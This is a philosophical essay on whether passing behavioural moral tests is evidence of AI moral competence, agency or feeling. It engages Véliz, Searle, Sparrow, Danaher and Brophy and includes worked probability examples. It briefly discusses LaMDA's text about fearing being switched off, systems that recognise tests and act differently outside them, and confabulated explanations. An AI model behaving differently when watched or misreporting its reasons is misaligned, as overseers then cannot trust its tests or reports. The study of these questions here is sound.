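Semler's case is stronger on caring. Many philosophers who follow Hume define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board without feeling anything in particular. Hume himself wrote that we know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel. A system could therefore have a state that reliably steers it away from hurting people, whether or not it feels anything. Véliz thinks talk of an algorithm's "drives" is only figurative, but she then needs an argument that caring has to be felt, and Hume's theory of motivation doesn't provide one.

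A perfect moral zombie feels nothing but behaves exactly as a sentient person would, so no behaviour could tell them apart. Behaviour can still be evidence of feeling in real creatures. When a dog limps and guards its paw, we conclude that it is in pain, partly because its body and evolutionary history resemble ours. A language model that writes "that hurts" has learned from text in which people wrote the same thing, so we would expect it to write this whether or not it feels anything.

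Véliz makes one prediction that tests can check. She doubts that an unfeeling algorithm could ever match human moral judgement, because it would follow instructions that only stand in for moral reasons. A rule against making people cry, for example, would forbid vaccinating children, and an exception for vaccines would leave other cases uncovered. This objection fits a program with written rules better than it fits a language model, which can discuss an unfamiliar case without anyone adding an exception. If models keep doing well on new cases, her prediction will look wrong, but her main argument would be unaffected because it concerns what the system feels.

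Other philosophers require a kind of consciousness that behaviour can reveal more easily. Neil Levy holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance (Caruso, 2015, *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*). A nurse who gives the wrong drug because someone swapped the labels, for example, is not conscious of the danger. A review of Levy's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, explains that he identifies conscious states with those that the mind "broadcasts" to all its subsystems, which makes deliberation and flexible behaviour possible. Testers could look for signs of this broadcasting by checking whether a system uses the same fact across many tasks.

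In *Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2022) reply that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it. Semler agrees with Levy that a moral agent must have information available for reasoning and memory, but denies that having that information must feel like anything.

### People who cannot feel pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which people never feel pain normally, offers a partial test of step 3. If nobody could understand pain without having felt it, people with this condition should be poor judges of other people's pain.

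In 2006, Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer compared such patients with people who feel pain normally. The two groups gave similar ratings to painful situations described in words, and the patients inferred pain from facial expressions about as readily as the others did. But when both groups watched videos of people getting hurt without showing or voicing any pain, the patients gave lower and more variable ratings and found the videos less distressing. Their judgements of pain also depended strongly on how much emotional empathy they had.

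So people can know a good deal about pain without having felt it normally, although they may underestimate it when nobody shows distress. But the study measured estimates of pain rather than moral understanding, and Véliz could say that the patients extrapolated from the fear, grief and disappointment they had presumably felt. The results count against the claim that one must have felt pain in particular, but one may still need to have felt something.

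The videos also suggest a way to test AI systems. A tester could describe a patient who wakes during surgery but cannot move or make a sound. A system that had merely learned to associate suffering with screams and tears would underestimate how bad this is. Recognising how bad it is would show some grasp of when pain occurs and why it matters, but would not show whether the system had ever felt anything.

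### Moral judgement in psychopaths

Véliz uses psychopaths to answer the suggestion that algorithms would be moral agents if they were more intelligent. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent, but they show little guilt or sympathy, and Véliz follows Levy in denying that they are full moral agents. They can also feel pleasure and pain, so sentience is evidently not enough for full moral agency. Véliz replies that she claims only that sentience is necessary.

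Véliz also cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous. This only weakly supports her view, because a correlation does not show that dulled pain causes callousness. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that people can feel empathy for others' pain without experiencing pain normally themselves.

Later studies have weakened the early evidence that psychopaths judge moral questions differently from other people. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths in secure hospitals failed to separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They tended to say that both would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. But they may have condemned everything to look good. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and two colleagues removed that incentive by telling prisoners how many of the listed acts other people had judged wrong regardless of the rules. The prisoners'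 overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although their scores on some component traits did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found only small links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

Most psychopaths seem able to tell what other people count as wrong. It is less clear whether they understand *why* it is wrong, because someone can sort acts correctly by remembering how others react to them. Semler suggests that psychopaths may understand morality but not care about it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than non-agents. She adds that even if they are not moral agents, the reason may be their other problems with rational self-control rather than their lack of feeling.

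Philosophers often compare psychopathy with autism. Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people can lack empathy but still think conscientiously about right and wrong, so empathy is not necessary for moral agency. Elisa Aaltola replies that working out what others feel and sharing their feelings are different kinds of empathy. On the account she relies on, autistic people have difficulty with the first but not the second, while psychopaths have the opposite pattern. This makes it plausible that shared feeling matters in human moral life, though the account generalises about two varied groups. It is weaker evidence about machines, which might take other people's interests into account in some other way.

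The main lesson of this research for testers is that a system's moral verdicts are a poor guide to concern. Concern shows more clearly in how the system acts when doing right means giving something up.

### The Chinese room

In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an enormous rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to match the symbols by their shapes and passes out other symbols. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them.

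Suppose someone writes that her mother has dementia and keeps asking for her husband, who died last year. Should she tell her mother the truth every time? The reply from the room says that hearing the news afresh each morning would only cause grief, and suggests looking at photographs of him instead. The man doesn't know that the question is about a mother, or even that it is a moral question. Applied to moral words, Searle's argument runs as follows:

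1. The man follows a program that gives good moral answers.
2. He does not understand the moral words in them.
3. In running the program, a computer does nothing relevant to understanding that he does not do.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding moral words.
5. A moral agent must understand moral words, or at least the concepts they express.
6. So running the program is not enough for moral agency.

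The "systems reply" is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stored symbols. The whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain can understand a sentence that no single neuron understands. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

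Defenders of the reply say that one head might then contain two sets of beliefs. The answers given in Chinese show detailed knowledge of the mother's illness, but if you ask the man about her in English, he has never heard of her.

This blocks step 4, because the man's ignorance no longer shows that nothing in the room understands. But it gives no reason to think that anything does. Block's machine, with its vast store of conversations, is also a system, and few people would say that it understands them. The systems reply therefore needs an account of which systems understand.

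Semler uses Alison Hills's account, on which moral understanding means grasping how a moral claim relates to the reasons why it is true. A person shows this by explaining their judgements and by reaching sensible ones in new situations, so behaviour is clearly relevant on this account. For example, a tester could add that the mother, when she was well, made her daughter promise never to lie to her about a death, and the advice should then at least address the promise. If Searle is right, however, even perfect advice would not establish that anything understood the question, because the man in his Chinese room could produce the same symbols without understanding them.

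### The life behind moral advice

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, bases an argument on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. With further treatment, Zack will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that replicates the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning, although he sees nothing wrong with using an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage.

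Sparrow gives two reasons for the difference. A moral decision belongs to the person who faces it, so Adam remains responsible whatever advice he takes. Moral advice also gets part of its force from the adviser's life. Someone who has sat with a dying parent can stand behind what she says. The same words can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that a machine has no such life, and no face or voice that could show us it is serious. He concludes that it can give ethical advice at most in the way a book can.

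The story does not show that the app's advice is bad. Adam would have been just as shallow if he had called a panel of real ethicists, obeyed them, and thought no more about it. A book can also help. If Adam found an anonymous note with the question "What would Zack have wanted?", it would be a good question whoever wrote it.

Sparrow's second claim is therefore mainly about how much weight we should give someone's advice (their authority), rather than their competence. A trainee doctor may notice everything that matters in Zack's case but still lack the authority of a colleague who has advised families for 30 years. The colleague's experience gives Adam a reason to trust her, but doesn't show that the trainee's reasoning is any worse.

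Sparrow would resist this separation. Following Gaita, he holds that shallowness and sentimentality are ways of being wrong about a moral question, not just causes of mistakes, and he denies that ethical expertise exists. But shallow thinking usually leaves something out, such as Zack's own wishes, and a test of reasons can detect the omission. Moral authority is harder to test. A long record of good advice might give us grounds to rely on a machine, but Sparrow thinks moral authority is not a matter of reliability.

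His further argument about agency is that a machine could face a moral decision of its own only if it made sense to suppose that the machine might feel remorse and that guilt might blight its life. He struggles to imagine this. He also thinks no amount of output could settle whether a machine's words matched its inner state. On his view, we usually see remorse in people's faces and bodies rather than infer it from evidence.

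If so, a written test can't reveal remorse in a machine. A machine with an expressive body that shared our daily lives might be different, though Sparrow suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all. Yet we sometimes recognise remorse in a letter from a stranger. Sparrow can reply that we already know the stranger is human, but then our confidence depends on background knowledge as well as what we see.

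### Acting for the right reasons

Writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that a machine would fall short morally even if it always did the right thing. They imagine a racist who joins the army when his country is defending itself against an invasion. He kills only enemy soldiers and obeys the laws of war, but he kills them because he hates their ethnic group. Most of us would find this disturbing. They also imagine a soldier who is indifferent to harming people. An autonomous weapon would resemble the second soldier, because it would have neither good nor bad motives.

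Their argument has two main premises. The first is that morally good action requires acting for the reasons that make the act right. The second is that machines can't act for reasons, because doing so requires either beliefs and desires or the ability to treat a consideration as counting in favour of an act. It follows that even a machine's flawless conduct would lack something that matters morally.

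The first premise is plausible, at least for praise. Véliz quotes Nomy Arpaly's view that people deserve moral praise for a right act only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. But Arpaly's work also counts against a very demanding reading of the second premise. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and Arpaly thinks he deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity. If she is right, a person can act for a moral reason without judging that it is one. Huck has feelings, though, so the example doesn't show that an unfeeling machine could do the same.

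Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system without feelings could be reliably committed to principles of justice. They start from John Rawls's idea that citizens have a capacity for a sense of justice, which includes acting *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. On their reading, Rawls's main concern is with people who comply only while it suits them. Someone who acts from the principles would also comply when it was against their interests. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason why this commitment would require feelings, although they deny that any current system has the full capacity for a sense of justice.

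On this account, researchers can test the condition. For example, they could simulate a vote on minority rights, put the system in the majority in one version and in the minority in another, and see whether it defends the same rules in both. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

But reliability is not enough. Suppose the army drills the indifferent soldier so thoroughly that he would never break the laws of war, whatever he stood to gain. He would have followed the opposite rules just as reliably if the army had drilled him in those. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar even suggest that a monitor that blocks forbidden actions could help fill the role that motives play in people. This seems too generous, since a thief is not honest just because a guard always stops him.

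A better test would also change the morally relevant facts, as in the variations on Sam's lie. A system that hides a woman's address from her violent former husband should still give it to an ambulance crew that needs it to save her life. A system that merely followed a rule against sharing addresses would refuse the crew too.

Even the right pattern of answers might not convince someone who thinks that acting for a reason requires feeling its force. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Kant thought we could never be certain of our own motives, so we can't fairly demand proof of a machine's motives. They add that researchers can intervene in a model's internal activity to see which considerations affect its conclusions, which they cannot do nearly as precisely with people.

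The paper's conclusion is about who counts as a person in Rawls's political theory, which is deliberately neutral on disputed theories of the mind. The conclusion is therefore compatible with the view that moral agency in a fuller sense requires feeling. But the paper's account of acting from principles does not depend on Rawls, and it shows how a system without feelings could meet at least part of the condition.

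### Agency without mental states

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a much less demanding account of moral agency in 2004. Tollon (2019) explains in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* that they call something an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its own state without direct outside influence, and can change the rules by which it does so. An email filter that learns which messages its user wants meets all three conditions. An agent is a *moral* agent if it can cause moral good or harm, so a filter that hid a message about an urgent cancer scan would seem to qualify.

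Floridi and Sanders distinguish identifying the source of a harm from holding that source responsible, so they don't conclude that we should blame the filter. Parents make a similar distinction when they recognise that a small child has done something wrong without judging the child as they would an adult. Véliz objects that identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone we can hold responsible.

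This dispute is partly about what "moral agent" means. The filter is not a moral agent if the term requires being able to act for moral reasons and answer for what one does. If the term means only an adaptable source of good or harm, observing the filter's behaviour is enough to show that it qualifies. But a behavioural moral test would then be unnecessary, because even a system that gave terrible answers could be a moral agent.

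Tollon goes further and argues that machines could be morally responsible without having mental states. He reasons that we cannot verify other people's mental states, so if moral agency required such states, we could not be sure that other people were moral agents. He holds that any acceptable account of moral agency must count them as moral agents.

What moral agency requires is a separate question from how we find out whether someone has it. Murder requires intent, for example, and juries convict people of it without being able to look into their minds. We also have better evidence about people than about machines, because each of us knows from our own case that one human being has thoughts and feelings, and other human beings are built in much the same way.

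Tollon also points out that we imprison psychopaths even if the punishment means nothing to them, and suggests that we could likewise hold a machine responsible and reprogram it. But he says that imprisoning psychopaths is useful because it keeps dangerous people away from others. We also quarantine people with infectious diseases without blaming them. Véliz argues that locking up a robot would be only for show, because a robot that values nothing has nothing to lose.

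Tollon and Véliz also appeal to practical consequences. Tollon discusses a bank's algorithm that rejects Black applicants for mortgages although nobody designed it to. He thinks that if no human is at fault, holding the algorithm responsible would fill the gap in responsibility. Véliz fears that blaming algorithms would let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. These are good reasons to think carefully about whom the law should hold liable, but they are not evidence about whether the algorithm is a moral agent.

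Semler's account is more demanding than Tollon's but does not require consciousness. She argues that a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. A robot could in principle meet these conditions without feeling anything. The email filter cannot act intentionally, because that requires mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions.

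Semler argues that existing AI systems fail too. In her January 2025 thesis, she concludes that they lack mental states and have only a minimal level of the moral competence that agency requires. Newer systems may be more competent, but better test scores would not necessarily show that they have mental states. On one theory she considers, a system has beliefs if it shows the right patterns of behaviour, so richer and more coherent behaviour could change the conclusion. On another, beliefs are internal representations, and researchers would have to look for them inside the system.

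She also thinks an unconscious moral agent could not play some of the roles people play in one another's moral lives. A robot might settle a dispute between neighbours fairly, explain its decision and correct its mistakes, but it could not feel sorry for the neighbour who lost.

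## What a passed test is evidence for

Suppose a nurse joins a hospital ward, and within a few months her colleagues trust her moral judgement. They have seen her ask a frightened patient what he wants before anyone mentions sedation, and admit to giving a dose late. They haven't examined her brain or checked that she is conscious. According to the parity argument, if behaviour is good enough evidence of a person's moral competence, consistency requires us to accept the same behaviour as good enough evidence of a machine's.

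### Ethical behaviourism

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, gives an argument of this kind, although his is about moral status:

1. If a robot behaves roughly like a being that we agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave roughly like such beings.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

The first premise is about evidence. Danaher accepts that a dog may matter morally because it can feel pain, but we learn that it feels pain from how it yelps and recoils when hurt. If a robot consistently does the same things in the same circumstances, we must either give it the same consideration or stop relying on those signs in dogs. To show that what a being is made of is irrelevant, Danaher imagines a man who learns that his loving spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. Danaher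 thinks it would be cruel for the man to conclude that his spouse no longer matters.

An argument about moral status doesn't automatically apply to moral competence or agency. Danaher says in *What Matters for Moral Status* that his method also works for friendship and love, and that only the relevant behaviour changes. For moral agency, that behaviour would have to include far more than answers to dilemmas. The nurse's colleagues have seen her keep promises that required sacrifice, notice problems that nobody pointed out, and change her behaviour after apologising. A system that matches her on a written test matches only a small part of the relevant behaviour.

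Mistakes about moral status and moral competence also have different consequences. Danaher leans towards a low threshold for moral status, on the grounds that neglecting a being that deserves concern is worse than showing concern to one that doesn't. But if a hospital wrongly credits a system with good moral judgement, patients may suffer. The threshold for moral competence should therefore be high, because wrongly crediting a system is the worse mistake.

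Ethical behaviourism also allows more kinds of evidence than a behavioural moral test provides. Danaher counts anything we can observe from outside, including brain activity, as behaviour, so he could accept experiments on a model's internal activations. He gives ordinary behaviour priority because neuroscientists learn what a pattern of brain activity means by asking people what they are feeling. But people first checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, and now use thermometers to correct that sense. Evidence from inside a system could likewise come to correct what we infer from its answers.

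### Novelli's pragmatic case

Novelli argues that we can't wait for certainty about whether machines feel anything. He imagines a power surge at a hospital that will either kill a terminally ill patient or wreck the hospital's AI doctors. Somebody has to choose, and the right choice depends partly on whether the AI doctors can be wronged.

He proposes looking for tasks that people do badly when they lack a certain feeling. If a machine reliably does such a task well, that is some evidence that it has the feeling. He picks the task of talking competently about right and wrong, which he thinks psychopaths do badly because moral words don't carry the usual emotions for them.

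The method assumes that feelings and abilities occur together. Novelli takes one reason for this from Karl Popper and John Eccles, who argued that evolution would not have preserved conscious feelings unless they did something useful. He adds that even if feelings did nothing themselves and were only a side effect of the processes that produce good behaviour, good behaviour would still be a reliable sign of them.

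This argument is reasonable for animals but weaker for machines. Birds evolved to fly by flapping their wings, but engineers built aeroplanes that fly without flapping. Training might similarly produce competent moral talk without any feeling.

Language models have also become much better at talking about morality since Novelli wrote in 2018. He could cite a Google chatbot that, when asked what was immoral, replied "the fact that you have a child". Anyone who accepts his criterion should count this improvement as evidence that today's models have feelings. But the evidence is weak, because the models learned to talk that way from human writing. The later research that found only small links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement weakens it further.

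Novelli's more general point still holds. Evidence can justify a decision without being proof, and how much evidence we need depends on what happens if we are wrong.

### The gaming problem

A nurse's colleagues know more about her than how she behaves on the ward. They know that she has a human brain and grew up among people who told her when her unkindness hurt them. If someone with that background treats patients considerately, she is very probably responding to their needs. But developers train a language model to produce the kind of text that people write, so it may write considerate things for that reason alone.

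In an essay carried by YFile (2023), Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a "gaming problem" in judging whether an AI is sentient, meaning able to feel. They begin with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who leaked his conversations with the company's language model LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. LaMDA had produced text describing a deep fear of being turned off. When a person reports such a fear, the report is good evidence of it. But LaMDA's training data contained plenty of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so we should expect it to produce believable ones whether or not it feels anything, and even without any intention to deceive.

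The other example is a robotic patient, built at Imperial College London, on which trainee doctors can practise judging how hard to press. It grimaces when someone presses too hard. The grimace is a sign only of pressure, not of pain as it would be in a person.

Animals don't raise the same difficulty, because an octopus that nurses an injury has not learned what humans accept as evidence of pain. Birch makes a similar point about mice in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*.

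So the parity argument is incomplete, because consistency requires us to draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, and behaviour is only part of the evidence. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller gave an earlier version of this reply, saying that a robot's behaviour expresses nothing as long as we can explain it by the robot's design and programming. Danaher answers that genetically engineered babies would deserve the same moral status as any others. That is true, but their engineered genes would give us no reason to think that they cried without being in pain, whereas training a system to write like a person does give us a reason to think that it might write "I'm sorry" without remorse. The alien spouse would also be a harder case if the doctors added that the alien had learned to be loving by copying recordings of happy marriages.

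Jilles Smids argues in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) that ethical behaviourism is strongest when it relies on inference to the best explanation. If so, a machine's origins matter whenever they supply a rival explanation of its behaviour.

Henry Shevlin has also raised the gaming problem, and Danaher replies that people can game any test of a mental capacity. Some beat lie detectors by controlling their breathing or clenching their muscles. He thinks the best we can do is use varied tests and keep updating them. He is right that no test is immune, but variety helps only if an imitator would find some of the tests hard. Standard dilemmas from a hundred textbooks could all be in the training data.

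Andrews and Birch overstate the problem when they claim that a sign offers no evidence once a system can game it. The sign loses value only to the extent that an imitator would show it too. The problem is less serious for moral competence than for sentience. A system can easily describe fear without feeling any, but without some internal process that responds to morally relevant facts, it would find it much harder to keep giving good verdicts on unfamiliar cases where changing one such fact can reverse the answer.

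To get round the problem, Andrews and Birch recommend looking for deep features that a system cannot fake, such as the kinds of computation it performs. They hope that studying octopuses, crabs and bees will show which features sentience requires. Such studies are unlikely to tell us much about moral practices such as keeping promises. But researchers already have a fair idea of what to look for in a morally competent system, which is an internal state that represents a morally relevant fact and changes the system's verdict accordingly.

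### Measuring moral goodness in people

Moral measurement is difficult even when nobody doubts that the subject is a moral agent. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, ask whether psychologists could build a "moralometer" that accurately ranked people by how good they are overall. It would have to meet four demanding requirements.

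A moralometer, a measure of how good a person is overall, can work only if there are facts about overall goodness. It must also pick out the right traits and weigh them correctly, so that it can compare an honest but cold person with a kind one who tells lies. Finally, it must apply consistently to everyone, even though giving away $100 might mean little to one person while another needs the money for her children's dental treatment.

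Researchers who want to measure how moral a person is could let judges apply their own standards, for example by rating the person from 0 to 100. Two judges might then give different scores because they disagree about what morality requires. Researchers could instead fix the criteria in advance, perhaps by counting charitable donations and how often the person eats meat, but the result would then depend on whether they had chosen the right criteria. People who test AI systems face the same choice. The comparative Moral Turing Test relies on readers' own standards, while *MoReBench* uses criteria that experts wrote beforehand.

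A single moral score for AI systems would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose one model never lies to users, while another tells small lies to spare their feelings but is better at noticing when someone is in danger. We can't determine from the test results which model is better overall, because that depends on how much honesty matters compared with vigilance.

Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a definition on which a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On this definition, a moral test doesn't validly measure competence if models' scores differ only because some have seen more of the questions or write longer answers. Sun and Schwitzgebel are not completely pessimistic, though. Validity can also be a matter of degree, and a measure too crude for one purpose may be good enough for another. Narrower traits such as honesty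 are somewhat easier to measure than overall goodness, so a hospital would do better to test whether a model gives proper weight to a patient's refusal of treatment than to ask how moral the model is.

### How much a pass raises the probability

We can extend the earlier example with invented numbers to moral agency. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 have the functional capacity described in step 2 of the argument and 800 are imitators. Before the test, a randomly chosen system has the capacity with probability 0.2. A capable system again passes with probability 0.9, so 180 of the 200 pass.

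Suppose first that the test uses familiar items, which an imitator passes with probability 0.6. Then 480 of the 800 imitators pass. Of the 660 systems that pass, 180 are capable, so a pass raises the probability that a system is capable from 0.2 to about 0.27.

On new items with controlled details, an imitator passes with probability 0.1, so 80 imitators pass. A pass then raises the probability of moral competence to 180/260, or about 0.69, as in the earlier example.

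Capable systems did equally well on both tests, so the whole improvement comes from the imitators' failures. Simply making a test harder would not have the same effect. If a capable system passed a very hard test with probability 0.3 and an imitator with probability 0.2, a pass would again raise the probability that the system is capable only to 0.27.

Passing a second set of new items would raise the probability to about 0.95, but only if an imitator that had passed the first set still had a 0.1 chance of passing the second. The imitator might have passed the first set with a trick that also works on the second, in which case the second pass would raise the probability less.

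An anti-functionalist about moral agency might set a further condition, such as consciousness. Suppose that a capable system meets this condition with probability 0.1, and that meeting it doesn't affect the test result, just as a moral zombie would do as well as its conscious twin. Then 20 of the 200 capable systems are full moral agents, and 18 of them pass. Among the 260 systems that pass the new items, the probability of full agency is 18/260, or about 0.07, compared with 0.02 before the test.

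| | Before the test | After passing familiar items | After passing new, controlled items | After passing a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional capacity | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Full moral agency | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

So even an anti-functionalist should accept that a pass is evidence of agency. Passing the new items raises the probability of agency and of the capacity by the same factor, about three and a half. But no improvement in the test can raise the probability of agency above 0.1, because even if every capable system passed and every imitator failed, only 20 of the 200 systems that passed would be agents.

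People will disagree about where this ceiling lies. A functionalist about moral agency thinks there is no further condition, so for them a good enough test could raise the probability of agency to 1. Someone certain that agency requires consciousness and that no machine is conscious will put the ceiling at 0, and for them a pass is no evidence of agency. Anyone in between would need a different kind of evidence to change their mind about the ceiling. The animal research that Andrews and Birch recommend might provide some, if the further condition is sentience.

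Novelli thinks feelings help with moral tasks, so he would question the assumption that the further condition makes no difference to the result. Dropping the assumption changes little here. Suppose all 20 of the full agents pass the new items instead of 18, while the total number of capable systems that pass stays at 180. The probability of agency after a pass is then 20/260, or about 0.08. To raise it much further, testers would need a task that capable but unfeeling systems usually fail, and it is hard to say what that task would be.

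### Criteria for deployment

Organisations that want to use AI systems may not need to know whether they are moral agents. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) assumes that language models are not, and asks only when their behaviour is reliable enough for morally important work. He calls his approach a form of "moral functionalism", but it is unrelated to Jackson and Pettit's theory of moral words, which has the same name. He also redefines moral competence as behavioural reliability, which is closer to consistently good moral performance.

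Brophy proposes ten criteria. A system's outputs should agree with widely accepted moral principles and suit the situation. It should stick to a coherent set of values, respect the fact that people's moral views differ, and resist attempts to mislead it. People should be able to correct it and get at least a partial justification of its decisions. It should be able to work independently within ethical limits, earn people's trust, and show enough "moral imagination" to go beyond its training data. Brophy admits that several of the criteria are hard to measure and describes them as partly aspirational.

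He illustrates them with hypothetical cases about a self-driving public bus. Suppose the bus is about to leave a stop when a woman runs towards it, chased by a man. It could wait for her, but if it waits too long, the man will get on too. The woman's safety doesn't depend on whether the bus is conscious, but the bus company needs to know that the bus will handle such situations well and that engineers can correct it if it doesn't.

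The facsimile problem still matters because the company can't test every situation the bus will meet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capable systems and imitators both handle 98% of routine situations well. In unusual situations, capable systems do well 90% of the time and imitators 40%. If the bus has passed only familiar items, its chance of handling an unusual situation well is about 54%. If it has also passed new items, its chance is about 75%. The company could ignore the difference between capable systems and imitators if the bus met only routine situations, but a bus on public roads will also meet unusual ones.

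Brophy's view of explanations has a similar limit. Language models often construct an explanation after reaching a decision, and it may not describe what produced the decision. He proposes a standard of "sound confabulation": the reasons offered should justify the decision, whether or not they caused it. This may be enough for judging a single decision. If the bus explains that it waited because the woman was in danger, it has given a good reason. But if it actually waited because it waits for everyone who runs, it may also hold the doors open for the man.

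### Attribution by best explanation

Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that we should say a system has an ethics of its own, rather than one its designers imposed, only if it can work out which moral principles to follow, form intentions based on them, and revise them when it finds that they conflict. Lu defines these capacities by their functional roles and does not require consciousness.

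Lu compares this with a change in how people described game-playing machines. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive computation and human-designed evaluation rules. AlphaGo and its successors later beat top players at Go with strategies nobody had taught them, and professionals began to study and copy their moves. Lu thinks the best explanation was that AlphaGo had some insight into the game. Similarly, if a system responded to new moral cases in original ways, developed principles its designers had not supplied, and influenced how people think about morality, the best explanation would be that it had its own ethics. A system that merely followed rules or pursued rewards would show only "moral conformity".

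The originality of a system's moral principles is better evidence that they are its own than that they are right. We can judge a surprising move in Go by whether it wins games, but we have no comparable measure of whether a surprising moral principle is a discovery or a mistake. Its influence on people isn't such a measure, because people also adopt bad principles from persuasive speakers.

Lu recognises that a sophisticated imitator might seem to have all three capacities, but replies that scientists accept the best explanation without ruling out every imaginable alternative. This reply works against Block's lookup table, which is too big to exist, but imitation by a trained language model is a realistic alternative. In the example with 1,000 systems, imitation is the more probable explanation after a pass on familiar items, at 0.73. After a pass on the new items, the capacity is the more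 probable explanation, but it is still wrong about three times in ten.

Lu denies that current language models have an ethics of their own, partly because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next token (roughly, the next word). That reason fits badly with Lu's emphasis on what a system can do rather than how it does it. Lu also says that current models can't work out for themselves which principles to follow. This is a more relevant reason, but researchers would need to test whether it is true.

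### Reliance, delegation and blame

If a system met Lu's conditions, we could reasonably describe its moral views as its own and argue with them as we would with a person's. The system still might not be a moral agent, because Lu leaves open whether agency and responsibility require consciousness. Brophy's criteria are more useful for deciding how far we should rely on the system's views.

A physician deciding whether to hold a psychiatric patient can take a model's advice seriously on fairly modest evidence, because she can check its reasons herself. A hospital that relies on the model to flag neglected considerations needs more evidence, including how often the model misses something in cases like its own, because staff may stop looking for those considerations themselves. Delegation, in which the system decides and nobody checks each decision, requires good results on new cases, continued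 monitoring, and someone with the power to stop the system. The system doesn't need to be conscious for any of these uses.

A good test result is not enough to show that an AI system can be blamed for its actions. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies three conditions that Christian List and Philip Pettit set for holding an agent morally responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be capable of judging the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. A good test result is evidence mainly of the capacity to judge. Dai argues that AI systems fail the control condition, because a system can represent one action as better than another without being able to bring it about.

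This objection applies more clearly to a chatbot that only gives advice than to a system that can discharge patients itself. But suppose such a system discharges a patient who then comes to serious harm. It might explain its reasons very well and even write an apology. Functionalists and anti-functionalists about moral agency disagree about whether it could mean the apology, and it has no money of its own to compensate the patient. The hospital can pay compensation, explain why it trusted the system, and stop using it.

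Brophy therefore suggests that culpability probably lies with designers, companies or regulators. Dai recommends treating an AI system's conduct as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims decided what to build. In an inquiry into the discharge, the system's test results could still help the hospital show that it had good reason to trust the system, but they would not make the system answerable in the hospital's place.
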